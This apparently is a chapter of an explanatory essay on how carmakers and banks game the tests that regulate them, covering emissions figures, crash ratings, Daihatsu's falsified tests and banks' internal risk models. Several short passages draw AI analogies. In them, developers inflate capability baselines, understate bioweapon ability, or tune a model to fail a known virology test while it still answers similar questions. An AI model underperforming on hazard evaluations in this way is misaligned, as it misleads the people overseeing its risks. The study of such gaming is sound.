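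Some European practices were harder to classify. The EU had banned defeat devices in 2007, with an exception for protecting the engine. Manufacturers used that exception to justify "thermal windows", which reduced NOx controls outside a certain temperature range. Volkswagen's repair for its European cars kept the controls fully active only between 15 and 33°C and below 1,000 metres, and much of Europe is colder than 15°C for a good part of the year. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that manufacturers can't use the exception for a device that would have to operate for most of the year in normal driving. This test is workable because it depends on how often the exception would apply, so the court didn't need to establish the engineers' intent.

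### How far the official figures drifted

From 2013 the ICCT published an annual comparison of official and actual fuel use, based on sources such as drivers' own fuel records. Fuel use and CO2 emissions rise together, so the same gap applies to both:

gap = actual emissions / official emissions − 1

ICCT (2016) found that the gap between official and real-world CO2 emissions for new European cars had grown from about 9% in 2001 to 42% in 2015. The gap then levelled off, at 42% in 2016 and 39% in 2017, according to ICCT's *From laboratory to road* series, which by then covered 1.3 million cars in eight countries.

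Official emissions fell by 30% between 2001 and 2017, from 170 to 119 grams of CO2 per kilometre. If actual emissions were 9% higher than the official figures at the start and 39% higher at the end, they fell from about 185 to 165 grams, or 11%. The Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *New analysis shows real-world fuel economy ‘gap’ stabilising* likewise estimates that the growing gap cancelled about two-thirds of the official improvement.

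A gap between laboratory and real-world fuel use doesn't prove gaming, because no laboratory test can reproduce every journey. *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe* confirms that driving style, traffic and the way a car is equipped all affect fuel use. These factors could explain a steady gap of 9% better than one that more than quadrupled in 16 years, since traffic and driving habits probably didn't change that much.

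The timing also points to incentives. The gap more than doubled between 2009 and 2015. In 2009 the EU adopted binding CO2 targets for manufacturers, and many governments were starting to tax cars by their official emissions. The EU charged manufacturers for each gram by which their average exceeded the target. A penalty that rises gradually like this still gives manufacturers reason to game the test when doing so costs little, even if the lower figure doesn't take them across a threshold.

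### Who gained from the false figures

Car buyers may have benefited overall from manufacturers gaming the tests. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, modelled the European market and found that gaming misinforms buyers about fuel use but also saves manufacturers money, some of which they pass on to buyers through lower prices.

Suppose it costs €1,000 a car to meet the target honestly and €100 to meet it by gaming the test. If competition made the carmaker pass on the whole saving, the car would be €900 cheaper. The buyer would spend more on fuel than the label suggested, but no more than on the same car with an accurate label. The false label does harm when it leads someone to choose a car they would otherwise reject. If every label is wrong by the same percentage, this happens less often than one might expect.

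In their simulations, buyers gained on balance under a wide range of assumptions, even when the labels fooled them. The Cato Institute's *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, a summary of their 2018 working paper, reports that the price effect was often about ten times as large as the harm from distorted choices. The gain to buyers doesn't make up for the extra CO2, which harms people who got no discount, but it means that customers of a firm that games a safety rule may have little reason to complain.

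The summary also reports that the CO2 policy roughly tripled what a single firm could gain by gaming when all the others were honest. An honest manufacturer would have to raise its prices or accept a lower profit than a rival that gamed. Once a few firms start, the others are under pressure to follow, which may partly explain why the gap grew across the industry.

### What the new tests changed

From September 2017, the EU required new models to take a new laboratory test, the Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). It is longer and faster than the old one, has tighter tolerances and accounts for the weight of optional equipment. According to CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017), the ICCT expected the new test to cut the gap by about half, but Peter Mock, the ICCT's European director, warned that new loopholes could let the gap grow again.

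Both predictions look about right. The ICCT later used German drivers' fuel records to estimate the gap at about 8% for conventional cars registered in 2018 and 14% for those registered in 2022. Much of the initial improvement came from higher official figures. If a car emits 139 grams on the road and its official value rises from 100 to 120, the gap falls from 39% to 16%, but the car pollutes as much as before. The more accurate figure still helps buyers and governments.

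To measure the gap directly, the EU has required electronic fuel meters in all new cars since 2021. The meters record the fuel each car uses over its lifetime, and manufacturers and inspection stations pass on the readings. In March 2024 the European Commission published the first results, for about 600,000 cars and vans registered in 2021.

| Cars | Official test | Actual CO2 above the official value |
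|---|---|---|
| All new cars, 2001 | Old | 9% |
| All new cars, 2015 | Old | 42% |
| All new cars, 2017 | Old | 39% |
| Petrol, 2021 | WLTP | 24% |
| Diesel, 2021 | WLTP | 18% |
| Plug-in hybrids, 2021 | WLTP | About 250% |

The first three rows come from the ICCT's samples and the others from the meters, so the comparison is approximate. Plug-in hybrids did so badly because the official calculation assumed that owners would charge them often and drive mostly on electricity. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, found in later official data that plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted nearly five times their official value. The EU has since begun to assume less electric driving for newly approved models, a change that would have been hard to justify without data from ordinary use.

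If a meter records all driving, software has no separate test to detect. But the manufacturer builds the meter, and the rules allow an error of about 5%. The readings carried no penalty when the EU introduced them, so manufacturers had little to gain by distorting them. If regulators start charging companies based on these readings, someone will need to check the meters.

For NOx, the EU added a road test with portable instruments. It was already preparing this before the Volkswagen scandal. ICCT (2014) combined road data on 15 modern diesels, and nearly all the European data came from members of the group that was drafting the new rules. The EU's limit for diesel cars was 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre in the laboratory. On the road, the regulation multiplied this limit by a "conformity factor":

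| Conformity factor | Applied to new models from | NOx allowed on the road |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | September 2017 | 168 mg/km |
| 1.43 | January 2020 | 114 mg/km |
| 1.1 | September 2023 | 88 mg/km |

Portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory equipment, which justifies some allowance but not a factor of 2.1. That figure was a concession to give manufacturers time. Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors, and an EU court agreed in 2018 that the Commission had no power to weaken the limit in this way. A higher court overturned the judgment in 2022 because the cities weren't entitled to bring the case.

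Even the loosest factor made a considerable difference. On its best route in California, the Passat emitted about 220 milligrams per kilometre, which would have exceeded the limit of 168. In independent measurements, diesel cars that passed the road test have emitted well under half as much NOx as the models just before them. Of all the European reforms, this one has most clearly reduced pollution, probably because the regulator began measuring emissions where people breathe them. The test excludes extreme temperatures, high altitudes and very aggressive driving, so manufacturers still have less reason to control emissions in those conditions.

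### When manufacturers wanted a worse result

The EU planned to set its CO2 targets for 2025 and 2030 as percentage cuts from the WLTP emissions of new cars around 2020, so a manufacturer with high WLTP values then would have an easier target later. High values had little downside in the meantime, because the EU judged compliance on the old test until the end of 2020, and officials converted each car's results to an equivalent value under that test.

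In July 2018 the Commission disclosed that its Joint Research Centre had found signs that companies were taking advantage of this. The CO2 values that manufacturers declared were on average 4.5% higher than the values they measured, and in some cases 13% higher. Some test cars had also started with a depleted battery, so that the engine burned extra fuel to charge it, or had run with the start-stop system off. Under the old test, manufacturers had started with a full battery.

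If a manufacturer's cars really emitted 100 grams and it declared 104.5, a 15% cut would give it a target of

104.5 × 0.85 ≈ 88.8

instead of 85. It would have to cut its actual emissions by about 11%, and a quarter of the intended reduction would disappear before the policy began.

A company may declare higher emissions than it measures out of caution, because cars vary as they leave the factory and the manufacturer can get into trouble if one emits more than its declared value. But caution doesn't explain why anyone would switch off a fuel-saving system that most drivers leave on.

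The Commission tightened the test instructions later that year. The 2019 regulation that set the new targets then based the starting point on measured values for cars registered in 2020, so manufacturers could no longer raise it simply by declaring a higher number. They could still have benefited if the measurement itself was too high, so the instructions about batteries and start-stop systems also mattered.

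AI developers have similar baselines. Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends on whether the pace of progress doubles, so overestimating the earlier pace would make the threshold harder to reach. An auditor who looks only for scores that are too low would miss such an overestimate.

### What outsiders could measure

The West Virginia team could get the cars from ordinary owners, drive them on public roads and measure the harmful gas as it left the exhaust, without Volkswagen's permission, source code or inside help. The ICCT needed even less to study fuel use, since drivers could compare the fuel they bought with the distance they had travelled.

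The 1998 settlements over the earlier scandal didn't deter Volkswagen, but they helped to produce the instruments that caught it. *Measurement of In-Use, On-Board Emissions from Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2001) describes a mobile system for measuring truck emissions that West Virginia University built as part of the work under the settlements. Kappanna (2015), in *Development of a Reference Dataset to Evaluate PEMS Post-Processing Software*, says the road limits that followed increased interest in portable equipment.

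Volkswagen had still been selling the cars for about four years when the team tested them, and Thiruvengadam says that luck played a major role in the discovery. The measurements showed that emissions were too high but not why, and getting an answer took a regulator with the power to block sales. After the scandal, governments and independent organisations began testing on a much larger scale. *Road Tested* brings together laboratory and road measurements of 541 European diesel cars, mostly from those tests.

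Someone who suspects that an AI developer has understated a model's ability to help with biological weapons can't measure the harm in this way. A car emits NOx whenever its engine runs, but a dangerous ability may have no visible effect until somebody uses it.

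## Cars built to pass a known crash test

Volkswagen's diesels had low emissions in the laboratory because their software ran the engine differently there. A manufacturer can also do well on a test with a car that behaves the same everywhere, by engineering it mainly for the conditions the test covers. Here, narrow optimisation means improving a product so that it really passes a test, without extending the improvement to similar, untested conditions.

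When a car is built narrowly to pass a known crash test, its result is true, and anyone who repeated the test on a showroom car would get the same result. Detecting this narrow optimisation therefore requires a different test. Repeating the same test on an ordinary car can expose falsification, such as when a manufacturer submits a specially altered car or data from another test.

### Seven SUVs, hit on the other side

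The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurance companies fund, crashes cars and rates them Good, Acceptable, Marginal or Poor. Manufacturers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, but IIHS buys most of its test cars from dealers. No law requires a good rating, but buyers consult the ratings, and IIHS says manufacturers therefore design cars with its tests in mind.

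In 2012 the institute introduced a "small overlap" test, in which a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. The barrier overlaps a quarter of the car's width on the driver's side, as if the front corner had hit a tree. It misses the parts that absorb most of the energy in a frontal crash, which are nearer the middle, and can push the front wheel back towards the driver's feet. At first, only about 10% of vehicles were rated Good, while 40% were rated Poor.

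Carmakers responded quickly. *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* (Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues, 2014) describes three methods: reinforcing the cabin, adding energy-absorbing parts to the fenders, and adding structures that push the car sideways when it hits the barrier. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a Good rating.

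A manufacturer could make such changes on one side only. To find out whether any had, the institute ran passenger-side crash tests on seven small SUVs with Good driver-side ratings. The table gives the results from IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). Intrusion is how far the crash pushes the car's structure into the cabin.

| Model | Passenger-side rating | Compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
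| Hyundai Tucson (2016) | Good | Slightly worse structure, perhaps by chance |
| Buick Encore (2015) | Acceptable | Almost identical structure, but the driver dummy's head slid between the airbags |
| Honda CR-V (2015) | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion, perhaps by chance |
| Mazda CX-5 (2015) | Acceptable | Much more intrusion, although the two sides looked alike |
| Subaru Forester (2014) | Marginal | Much more intrusion, although the two sides looked alike |
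| Nissan Rogue (2014) | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion; the two sides looked different |
| Toyota RAV4 (2015) | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion, and the door opened; the two sides looked different |

Only the Tucson did about equally well on both sides. But the Encore's problem was its airbags, and no car is perfectly symmetrical, because the mountings for the steering wheel and pedals brace the driver's side. That leaves four models with a large structural difference between the sides. The RAV4 is the clearest case. According to News Sniffer's *Risks Higher for Front-Seat Passengers in Some S.U.V. Crashes, Tests Show*, an archived news report, the RAV4 was rated Poor on the driver's side in 2013 and Good in 2015, but Toyota hadn't made the same improvements for the passenger. For the Forester and CX-5, the institute could only infer from the results that the manufacturers had probably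 used thicker or stronger material on one side.

The institute also crashed the RAV4 and the CR-V on the passenger side in its older "moderate overlap" test, in which the barrier covers 40% of the car's width. Both did about as well as on the driver's side. Becky Mueller, who led the study, explained that manufacturers sell many of these models worldwide, and that countries where drivers sit on the right run the moderate test on that side. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test. The similar results in a crash that was tested on both sides fit the explanation that manufacturers were responding to the tests. However, two cars are little evidence, and the main front structure may be harder to build differently on each side.

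The automakers hadn't hidden anything. The institute had encouraged them to improve the driver's side first if that let them fix more models quickly, because many cars on the road carry only a driver. Still, more than 1,600 right-front passengers died in frontal crashes in the US in 2014.

Ford made a similar choice between versions of its F-150 pickup. IIHS (2015) normally tests a vehicle's best-selling body style, which for the F-150 was the crew cab, with four full doors. The crew cab rated Good. IIHS then tested the shorter extended cab and found that it lacked the crew cab's extra front structure. The extended cab rated Marginal, with the steering column pushed back nearly 8 inches. Ford told Autoblog (2015) that it had started with the crew cab because that version made up 83% of the truck's retail sales. Ford reinforced the extended cab for the next model year, and it rated Good, according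 to Consumer Reports. IIHS began testing two body styles of each large pickup.

### What the passenger-side rating changed

IIHS began rating the passenger side in 2017 and required a Good or Acceptable result for its top award for 2018. In the first round, 10 of 13 midsize cars rated Good, according to IIHS's *Status Report* (2017). None had a Marginal or Poor structure, and the main remaining problem was airbags that let the passenger's head slip past. Midsize cars may already have been better than small SUVs, so it is fairer to compare small SUVs across rounds. Five of seven rated Good in a later round, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*, compared with one of seven in the 2016 study.

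Pickups took longer to improve. Automotive World reported that of the 11 crew cabs the institute had rated on the passenger side by 2019, five were Marginal and one was Poor. A bad passenger-side result didn't always mean that a car had been designed just to pass the driver-side test. The Ford Explorer, an old design, rated Poor in 2018, but The Truth About Cars' *Two Aging Midsize SUVs Fail Latest Round of Crash Tests* (2018) notes that it had done about as badly on the driver's side.

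By March 2023 virtually every vehicle the institute tested rated Good on both sides. Since 2024 it has published a single small overlap rating, which Automotive Fleet describes as the lower of the two sides' results, so manufacturers can no longer get a better rating by strengthening only one side. That change came 12 years after the first driver-side test, and cars sold in the meantime with weaker protection on one side will be on the road for many more years.

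A similar gap had opened between the front and back seats. In newer vehicles, belted people in the second row now face a higher risk of fatal injury than those in front, which IIHS attributes to better airbags and seat belts in the front rather than a decline in the back. IIHS added a back-seat dummy to the moderate overlap test in 2022. In the new version, four of 13 midsize SUVs rated Good and six rated Poor, though all 13 protected the driver very well, according to IIHS's *Rear passenger protection falls short in most midsize SUVs*.

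### Daihatsu's altered cars

In April 2023, after a whistleblower's report, Daihatsu, a Japanese small-car maker owned by Toyota, disclosed that its staff had falsified side-impact tests that models had to pass before going on sale. They had cut notches into the back of the test cars' plastic door lining so that it would break without leaving sharp edges. The cars sold to customers had no such notches.

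In May Daihatsu admitted to a second deception, involving two hybrid models that had to pass a pole crash test on each side. It ran the left-side test in front of an official witness. It was supposed to run the right-side test itself and report the result, but it never ran that test and submitted left-side data instead. Requiring tests on both sides, as IIHS did to deal with narrow optimisation, did not prevent the false report.

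An independent committee then found 174 more irregularities in 25 categories of test. In all, the misconduct affected 64 models and three engines, according to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023). The earliest case dated from 1989, and Fortune (2023) reported that cases became more common from 2014. In some tests a timer set off the airbags. Such a test can show that a correctly timed airbag cushions a person, but not that the car's sensors will detect the crash in time. Toyota confirmed in its notice that Daihatsu tested several models with a different airbag control unit from the one in production cars.

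Daihatsu's Independent Third-Party Committee mainly blamed extreme pressure from tight, inflexible development schedules, and managers who left the people running the tests to cope alone. According to its summary, the staff who notched the doors feared a failed test would wreck the development and sales schedule. The person who filed the wrong pole-test data had neither the time nor a spare car to run the missing test, and thought the models were safe anyway. The committee's chair said Toyota wasn't responsible and that Daihatsu had been trying to meet expectations it had placed on itself, according to ARY News' *Daihatsu to halt all vehicle shipments*. Toyota conceded that the growing number of models it had taken from other makers since 2013 might have been a burden on Daihatsu.

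Daihatsu stopped shipping all its models. Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, announced a further investigation. In January 2024 it ordered the company to reform and withdrew approval for three small trucks. It also set up an expert panel on preventing such fraud, which published its report in December 2024.

MLIT's *ダイハツ工業（株）の型式指定申請における不正行為の報告について* (2023) reports 142 irregularities in Daihatsu's applications for Japanese approval. In 141 of them, Daihatsu had since checked that the vehicles met the standard or that the figures it had filed were valid. In the other, the doors of one model might not have unlocked properly after a side collision. Daihatsu had an interest in finding that its cars complied, but Toyota says that an outside testing company confirmed the results. If those results are right, most of the false tests were for cars that would have passed. Toyota's result for the RAV4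 was honest even though the car's passenger side was dangerous, so checking that a test is genuine does not establish that the car is safe.

### Whether better ratings go with fewer deaths

A manufacturer could reply that a good test is meant to make companies build to it. IIHS would agree, since it publishes its ratings partly to influence car design. If the reply is right, people should die less often in cars with better ratings, and IIHS has found that they do.

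| Test | Crashes studied | How much less likely the driver of a Good car was to die than the driver of a Poor one |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap (original) | Head-on, with a similar vehicle | 46% |
| Side (original) | Left side | 70% |
| Small overlap, driver's side | All frontal crashes | 12% |

The 12% probably understates what the small overlap test achieved. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) explains that federal records don't identify small overlap crashes, so the researchers had to include every kind of frontal crash. When the test began, small overlap crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars with Good moderate overlap ratings. If they also caused a quarter of the deaths in Poor cars, and the whole benefit came from them, the reduction in those crashes would be

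0.12 / 0.25 = 48%

This is only a rough figure, but it is close to the 46% for the moderate test.

Driver death risk differs little between the top two ratings. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, the study behind the 12% figure, reports an 11% reduction for cars rated Acceptable. The reduction for Marginal cars was 5%, which wasn't statistically significant. A manufacturer that spent money to move a car from Acceptable to Good may have made it hardly any safer.

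The study controlled for the driver's age and sex, the type and weight of the vehicle and the number of vehicles in the crash. But careful drivers may choose cars with good ratings, and a manufacturer that redesigns a car's structure may improve its brakes and seat belts at the same time. The institute is also evaluating its own tests. IIHS (2026) estimates that vehicle improvements in response to five of its tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024, compared with the deaths expected if the share of Good vehicles had never risen. Manufacturers would presumably have made some of those improvements anyway, so the tests probably saved fewer lives than that.

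Even so, careful drivers alone are unlikely to explain drops of 46% and 70%. Cars that do better in these tests very likely protect drivers better on the road. However, the small overlap study covered only the driver-side test, because the passenger seat is often empty, which makes passenger death figures hard to interpret. The evidence in favor of building to the test is therefore limited to the driver's seat, which manufacturers were designing for, and doesn't show whether passengers are better protected.

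### When building to the test is harmless

Suppose a redesign reduces deaths by a proportion r₁ in the crashes that a test represents, and by r₂, r₃ and so on in other kinds of crash. If w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the shares of all deaths that each kind caused before the redesign, then

overall reduction = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

The test gives information only about r₁. It is a good guide to the overall reduction if the other values of r are close to r₁, or if w₁ is close to 1. In a hypothetical example, small overlap crashes kill 800 drivers and 200 front passengers a year, and a redesign prevents 40% of deaths on whichever side it strengthens. Strengthening both sides saves 400 people a year, and strengthening only the driver's side saves 320. The one-sided redesign is still well worth having, but a buyer who assumes the rating covers both seats will put a passenger in a seat that is no safer than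 before.

Optimising for a test is therefore harmless when the cheapest way to pass also brings the same improvement in untested conditions. Test designers can't fully establish this in advance. Sherwood, Mueller and colleagues ran 16 full-scale crashes with three midsize models to find a test that would represent a range of small overlap crashes (*Development of a frontal small overlap crashworthiness evaluation test*, 2013). But the large gaps between the left and right sides appeared only after manufacturers redesigned their cars for the new test, and IIHS discovered them by running another test that manufacturers hadn't prepared for.

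The institute had already avoided the problem in its roof-strength test, where it chose at random which side of the roof to press. According to Mays, this ensured that manufacturers reinforced both sides. A company that strengthened only one side would have had an even chance of failing.

Narrow optimisation does more damage in a hazard test for an AI model than in a crash test. A developer might train a model until it fails a known virology test but can still answer similar questions. A car with one strong side still protects its driver in some crashes, because nobody chooses which corner hits the tree. Someone trying to make a weapon, however, can move on to the questions the model still answers. In the equation, w₁ then shrinks towards zero, so the improvement measured by the test provides almost no protection.

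## Banks that calculate their own risk scores

Regulators require every bank to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, known as capital, so that losses fall on shareholders before they reach depositors or taxpayers. Riskier loans require more capital, and many large banks estimate the risk themselves. These banks are therefore more like an AI developer that chooses its own evaluations than a car maker whose crash tests are designed by someone else.

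### What a lower estimate does

Suppose a bank has lent €1,000 million to companies and owns €200 million of government bonds. It has €80 million of capital and has borrowed the rest. To work out whether €80 million is enough, supervisors count each asset at a risk weight, a percentage that is higher for riskier assets. The traditional weights are 100% for loans to companies and zero for the bonds, so

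capital ratio = capital / risk-weighted assets = 80 / (1,000 × 100% + 200 × 0%) = 8%

That is the basic minimum in the standards of the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, although most banks now need more. A bank that uses its own model replaces the 100% weight with one that depends on each borrower's probability of default, the estimated chance that the borrower will fail to pay within a year. The weights below come from *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021), which applies the Basel formula to German banks.

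| Estimated probability of default | Risk weight | Risk-weighted assets (€ millions) | Capital ratio | Capital needed at 8% (€ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (traditional weight) | 100% | 1,000 | 8.0% | 80 |
| 0.54% | 76% | 760 | 10.5% | 61 |
| 0.38% | 65% | 650 | 12.3% | 52 |

If the bank lowers its estimate from 0.54% to 0.38% while its loans stay the same, its ratio rises by almost two percentage points and it needs about €9 million less capital, enough to support about €170 million more of similar loans.

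This formula has no notch, because the risk weight rises continuously with the estimate. It rises steeply for safe borrowers and more gently for risky ones. In an earlier draft of the paper, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015) calculate that cutting an estimate of 1% by half a percentage point reduces the risk weight by about 30 points, while the same cut to an estimate of 3% reduces it by about 8. A bank therefore gains from lowering any estimate, but it gains most on the loans that already look safest.

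### Why regulators accept the banks' own models

The first Basel agreement, in 1988, gave all ordinary company loans the same weight. A bank could replace a safe borrower with a riskier one and charge more interest without needing extra capital. The second agreement, which Germany introduced in 2007, was meant to end this by tying capital to the risk of each loan.

Banks also know things about their borrowers that a regulator doesn't. Hughes (2023) gives the example of a small business that has a blemished credit history but is now profitable and likely to stay so. A lender that has looked closely may see that the business is sound. If a regulator's cruder model sets the capital requirement, the loan may become too expensive to make.

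Supervisors approve the models rather than each estimate. In Germany, a bank had to submit a plan for moving its loans to the new approach, portfolio by portfolio. It had to show that it had used each model internally for at least three years and that the model measured risk well. After approval, the whole portfolio moved permanently, so the bank couldn't move only the loans that would benefit. The bank had to check the model against actual defaults every year. Loan officers could override an estimate, but if they did so often, the supervisor might demand a new model.

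These controls are serious, but many banks have more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and a model can meet every formal condition while the people who supply its information become a little less forthcoming.

### When the estimate starts to matter

Supervisors approved a German bank's portfolios at different times, so the bank's own risk estimates could determine its capital requirement for some loans but not yet for others. The bank had to report estimates for both groups. Behn and colleagues compared the two groups at the 45 banks that adopted the model-based approach, using central bank records from 2008 to 2012.

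| | Estimates set the capital | Portfolio awaiting approval |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, range over the five years | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average risk weight under the model formula | 49% | 59% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The loans with the lower estimates defaulted more often. The banks also charged more for them, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier, though interest rates were available for only a small part of the sample.

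The difference in averages could reflect different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues compared risk estimates for companies that had borrowed from two of these banks, where only one bank's estimate counted toward its capital requirement. That estimate was 22–29% lower than the other bank's for the same company in the same year. At the typical level of risk, correcting an understatement of that size would raise the capital requirement by 12.5–17.5%.

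The gap was widest among the loans with the lowest estimates, where the formula is steepest. In the lowest quarter, banks put the average probability of default at 0.06%, but 0.53% of the borrowers defaulted. Some of that ninefold difference would appear even if every bank were honest, because the lowest of many noisy estimates tend to be too low. Honest errors should also make the highest estimates too high, but in the riskiest quarter defaults were still about 1.2 times the estimate. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have required €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%. About €24 billion of that comes from the quarter with the lowest estimates, so honest errors probably inflate the total.

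Banks with less capital to spare also reported lower risk estimates for the same company in the same year. They had the most to gain, since a bank comfortably above its capital requirement benefits little from lowering it further.

Few of these banks seem to have lowered their existing risk estimates. When an existing loan relationship moved to the new approach, its estimate didn't change significantly. The problem was larger in new lending. Among loans under the model-based approach, the estimates for those made in the year after the reform understated 2009 defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than the estimates for those made in the year before it. One possible mechanism is that loan officers stopped recording unfavourable impressions, such as doubts about a company's managers, and supervisors couldn't detect the omissions. This would make an approved model less accurate without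 any change to its code. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law and say that their paper isn't about outright fraud.

### Several banks, one borrower

Large loans often come from a syndicate, a group of banks that each provide a share. These banks lend to the same borrower, so their estimates of its probability of default should be similar. Plosser and Santos (2018) compared these estimates in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk. The pattern remained after they allowed for fixed differences between banks, so habitual optimism at some banks can't explain it. It was stronger for large, risky and opaque borrowers, where a lower estimate saves the bank more or is harder to challenge.

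The weakly capitalised banks' estimates also explained loan prices less well. If these banks had reported lower risk because they understood the borrowers better, one would expect their estimates to explain prices better. In an earlier version, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, Plosser and Santos found differences across whole portfolios of up to one percentage point in the estimated probability of default.

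### Trading losses that the model didn't expect

Banks also use models to set capital for the securities and derivatives they trade. The traditional measure is value-at-risk, the loss that a bank expects to exceed on typically 1% of days, or two or three of the 250 trading days in a year. A supervisor can count the days with larger losses, so value-at-risk is much easier to check than an estimate of the chance that a particular company will fail.

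In *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) counted how often banks' losses exceeded the banks' own stated limits. This happened substantially more often in the quarter after a bank's capital fell. Their 2014 draft reported a threefold increase after a typical (one-standard-deviation) fall in capital. Under-reporting was worst when the whole financial system was under stress. The World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015) noted that the figures were therefore least informative when accuracy mattered most.

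Even an honest bank's risk model will fail in a crisis if it is based on quiet years, and the crisis will also reduce the bank's capital. To distinguish this from deliberate under-reporting, Begley and colleagues used a point in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of under-reporting changes abruptly. The results there supported the explanation that banks under-reported risk to save capital.

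The penalties for understating risk were weak. Under the traditional Basel formula, a bank's capital requirement was 3 times its reported value-at-risk, and the multiplier rose to at most 4 if losses exceeded the reported figure too often. Suppose a bank's true value-at-risk is €100 million, so its requirement should be €300 million. If it reports €70 million, its losses will exceed that figure on about 13 days a year (assuming they follow a normal distribution), which triggers the maximum multiplier. Its requirement is then 4 × 70 = €280 million, still €20 million less than if it had reported accurately. The supervisor could withdraw approval of the model, which would cost the bank far more, but the formula alone doesn't make accurate reporting the cheaper option. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) also concludes that the existing penalties for failed risk models don't deter misreporting.

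In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office exceeded its value-at-risk limit while its traders in London were building up an enormous position in credit derivatives. At the end of the month the bank introduced a new model, which halved the office's value-at-risk from $132 million to $66 million. The traders kept adding to the position while its losses grew. The bank later found that staff had copied data between spreadsheets by hand, and that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the market look calmer than it was. In May it returned to the old model and nearly doubled the average value-at-risk it had reported for the first quarter. The losses eventually exceeded $6 billion. The spreadsheet error may have been an accident, but the bank would surely have checked the model more thoroughly if it had doubled the office's measured risk.

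### Whether honest differences explain the results

Banks can disagree about risk for good reasons. For example, one may have lent to a company for 20 years while another first dealt with it last month. A bank that specialises in safe borrowers will rightly have low risk weights.

This objection is strongest against studies of whole banks. In *The manipulation of basel risk-weights*, Mariathasan and Merrouche (2014) followed 115 banks in 21 countries and found that risk-weighted assets fell relative to total assets once supervisors approved the banks' models. That fall could simply reflect more accurate measurement of safe loans, as the reform intended. But after controlling for the kinds of assets the banks held, they found that the fall was largest at weakly capitalised banks, which better measurement wouldn't obviously explain. However, their data can't show whether two banks rated the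 same loan differently.

The syndicate and German studies rule out portfolio differences as an explanation, because they compare banks' estimates of the same company's chance of default. The banks might still know different things about the company, but that would explain the results only if the differences followed a strange pattern. In the syndicates, banks would have to learn good news about their borrowers as their own capital fell. In Germany, banks would have to know more good news about borrowers in approved portfolios, yet charge them higher interest and see them default more often.

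Behn and colleagues argued against two further explanations in their 2015 draft. The first was that banks exaggerated the risk of loans still awaiting approval, to impress the supervisor. Exaggeration would have delayed approval, because a model also had to avoid overstating defaults, and it wouldn't explain why the gap was largest for the safest-looking companies. The second was that approval locked banks into models they couldn't adjust. If so, results should have been better where banks had more freedom, but they were worse under the "advanced" approach, which gives a bank more freedom by letting it also estimate how much it would lose after a default.

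The trading study compares each bank's forecast with that bank's own losses, so its weak point is market turbulence rather than differences in knowledge between banks. The studies have different flaws but find the same effect of thin capital, so an innocent explanation for all of their results is hard to believe.

### Smaller for one night

A bank can also change its real balance sheet briefly, around the date it is measured. The Basel Committee scores the world's largest banks on how much damage their failure would do, based on their size, their links to other firms and similar indicators. The score has traditionally relied on the year-end balance sheet. A score of 130 adds 1 percentage point to the required capital ratio, and each of the next few thresholds, 100 points apart, adds another half point. For a bank with €500 billion of risk-weighted assets, a half-point increase requires €2.5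 billion more capital. Unlike the formula for loans, this rule creates a notch, because the requirement jumps at each threshold.

Short-term loans secured by bonds, known as repos, are easy to stop for a few days. If a bank cuts its repos from €200 billion to €150 billion for the last five working days of the year, the year-end figure falls by 25%, but the average over 250 days falls by only 0.5%. Research for the Basel Committee found that banks in the scoring system shrank such activities at year-end. The year-end figure is accurate, but the bank poses the same risk as before for the rest of the year. Other firms that depend on this funding may have to pay more for it in late December.

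In March 2024 the Committee proposed basing most of the indicators on averages over the year. Experience with leverage requirements suggests that this would help. US banks use daily averages to calculate part of their requirement, while European banks could long use quarter-end figures, and repo borrowing dropped at the end of each quarter mainly at the European banks. Averages require more data, but they describe a bank better than figures from a single day do.

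### Limiting what the models can do

Regulators have four main ways to restrain internal models, and all of them were in use somewhere in late 2026.

| Remedy | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | 3% minimum, with more for the global systemic banks | Several minimums; regulators eased the one for the largest banks from April 2026 |
| Limits on inputs | Minimum default estimate of 0.05% for company loans; tighter limits on estimated losses | Older limits, which seldom decide the requirement |
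| Benchmarking | Yearly comparison of banks' estimates, plus inspections of models | Less formal, with reviews of large shared loans |
| Output floor | 55% in 2026, rising to 72.5% in 2030 | No 72.5% floor in force, but banks must also meet the full standard requirement |

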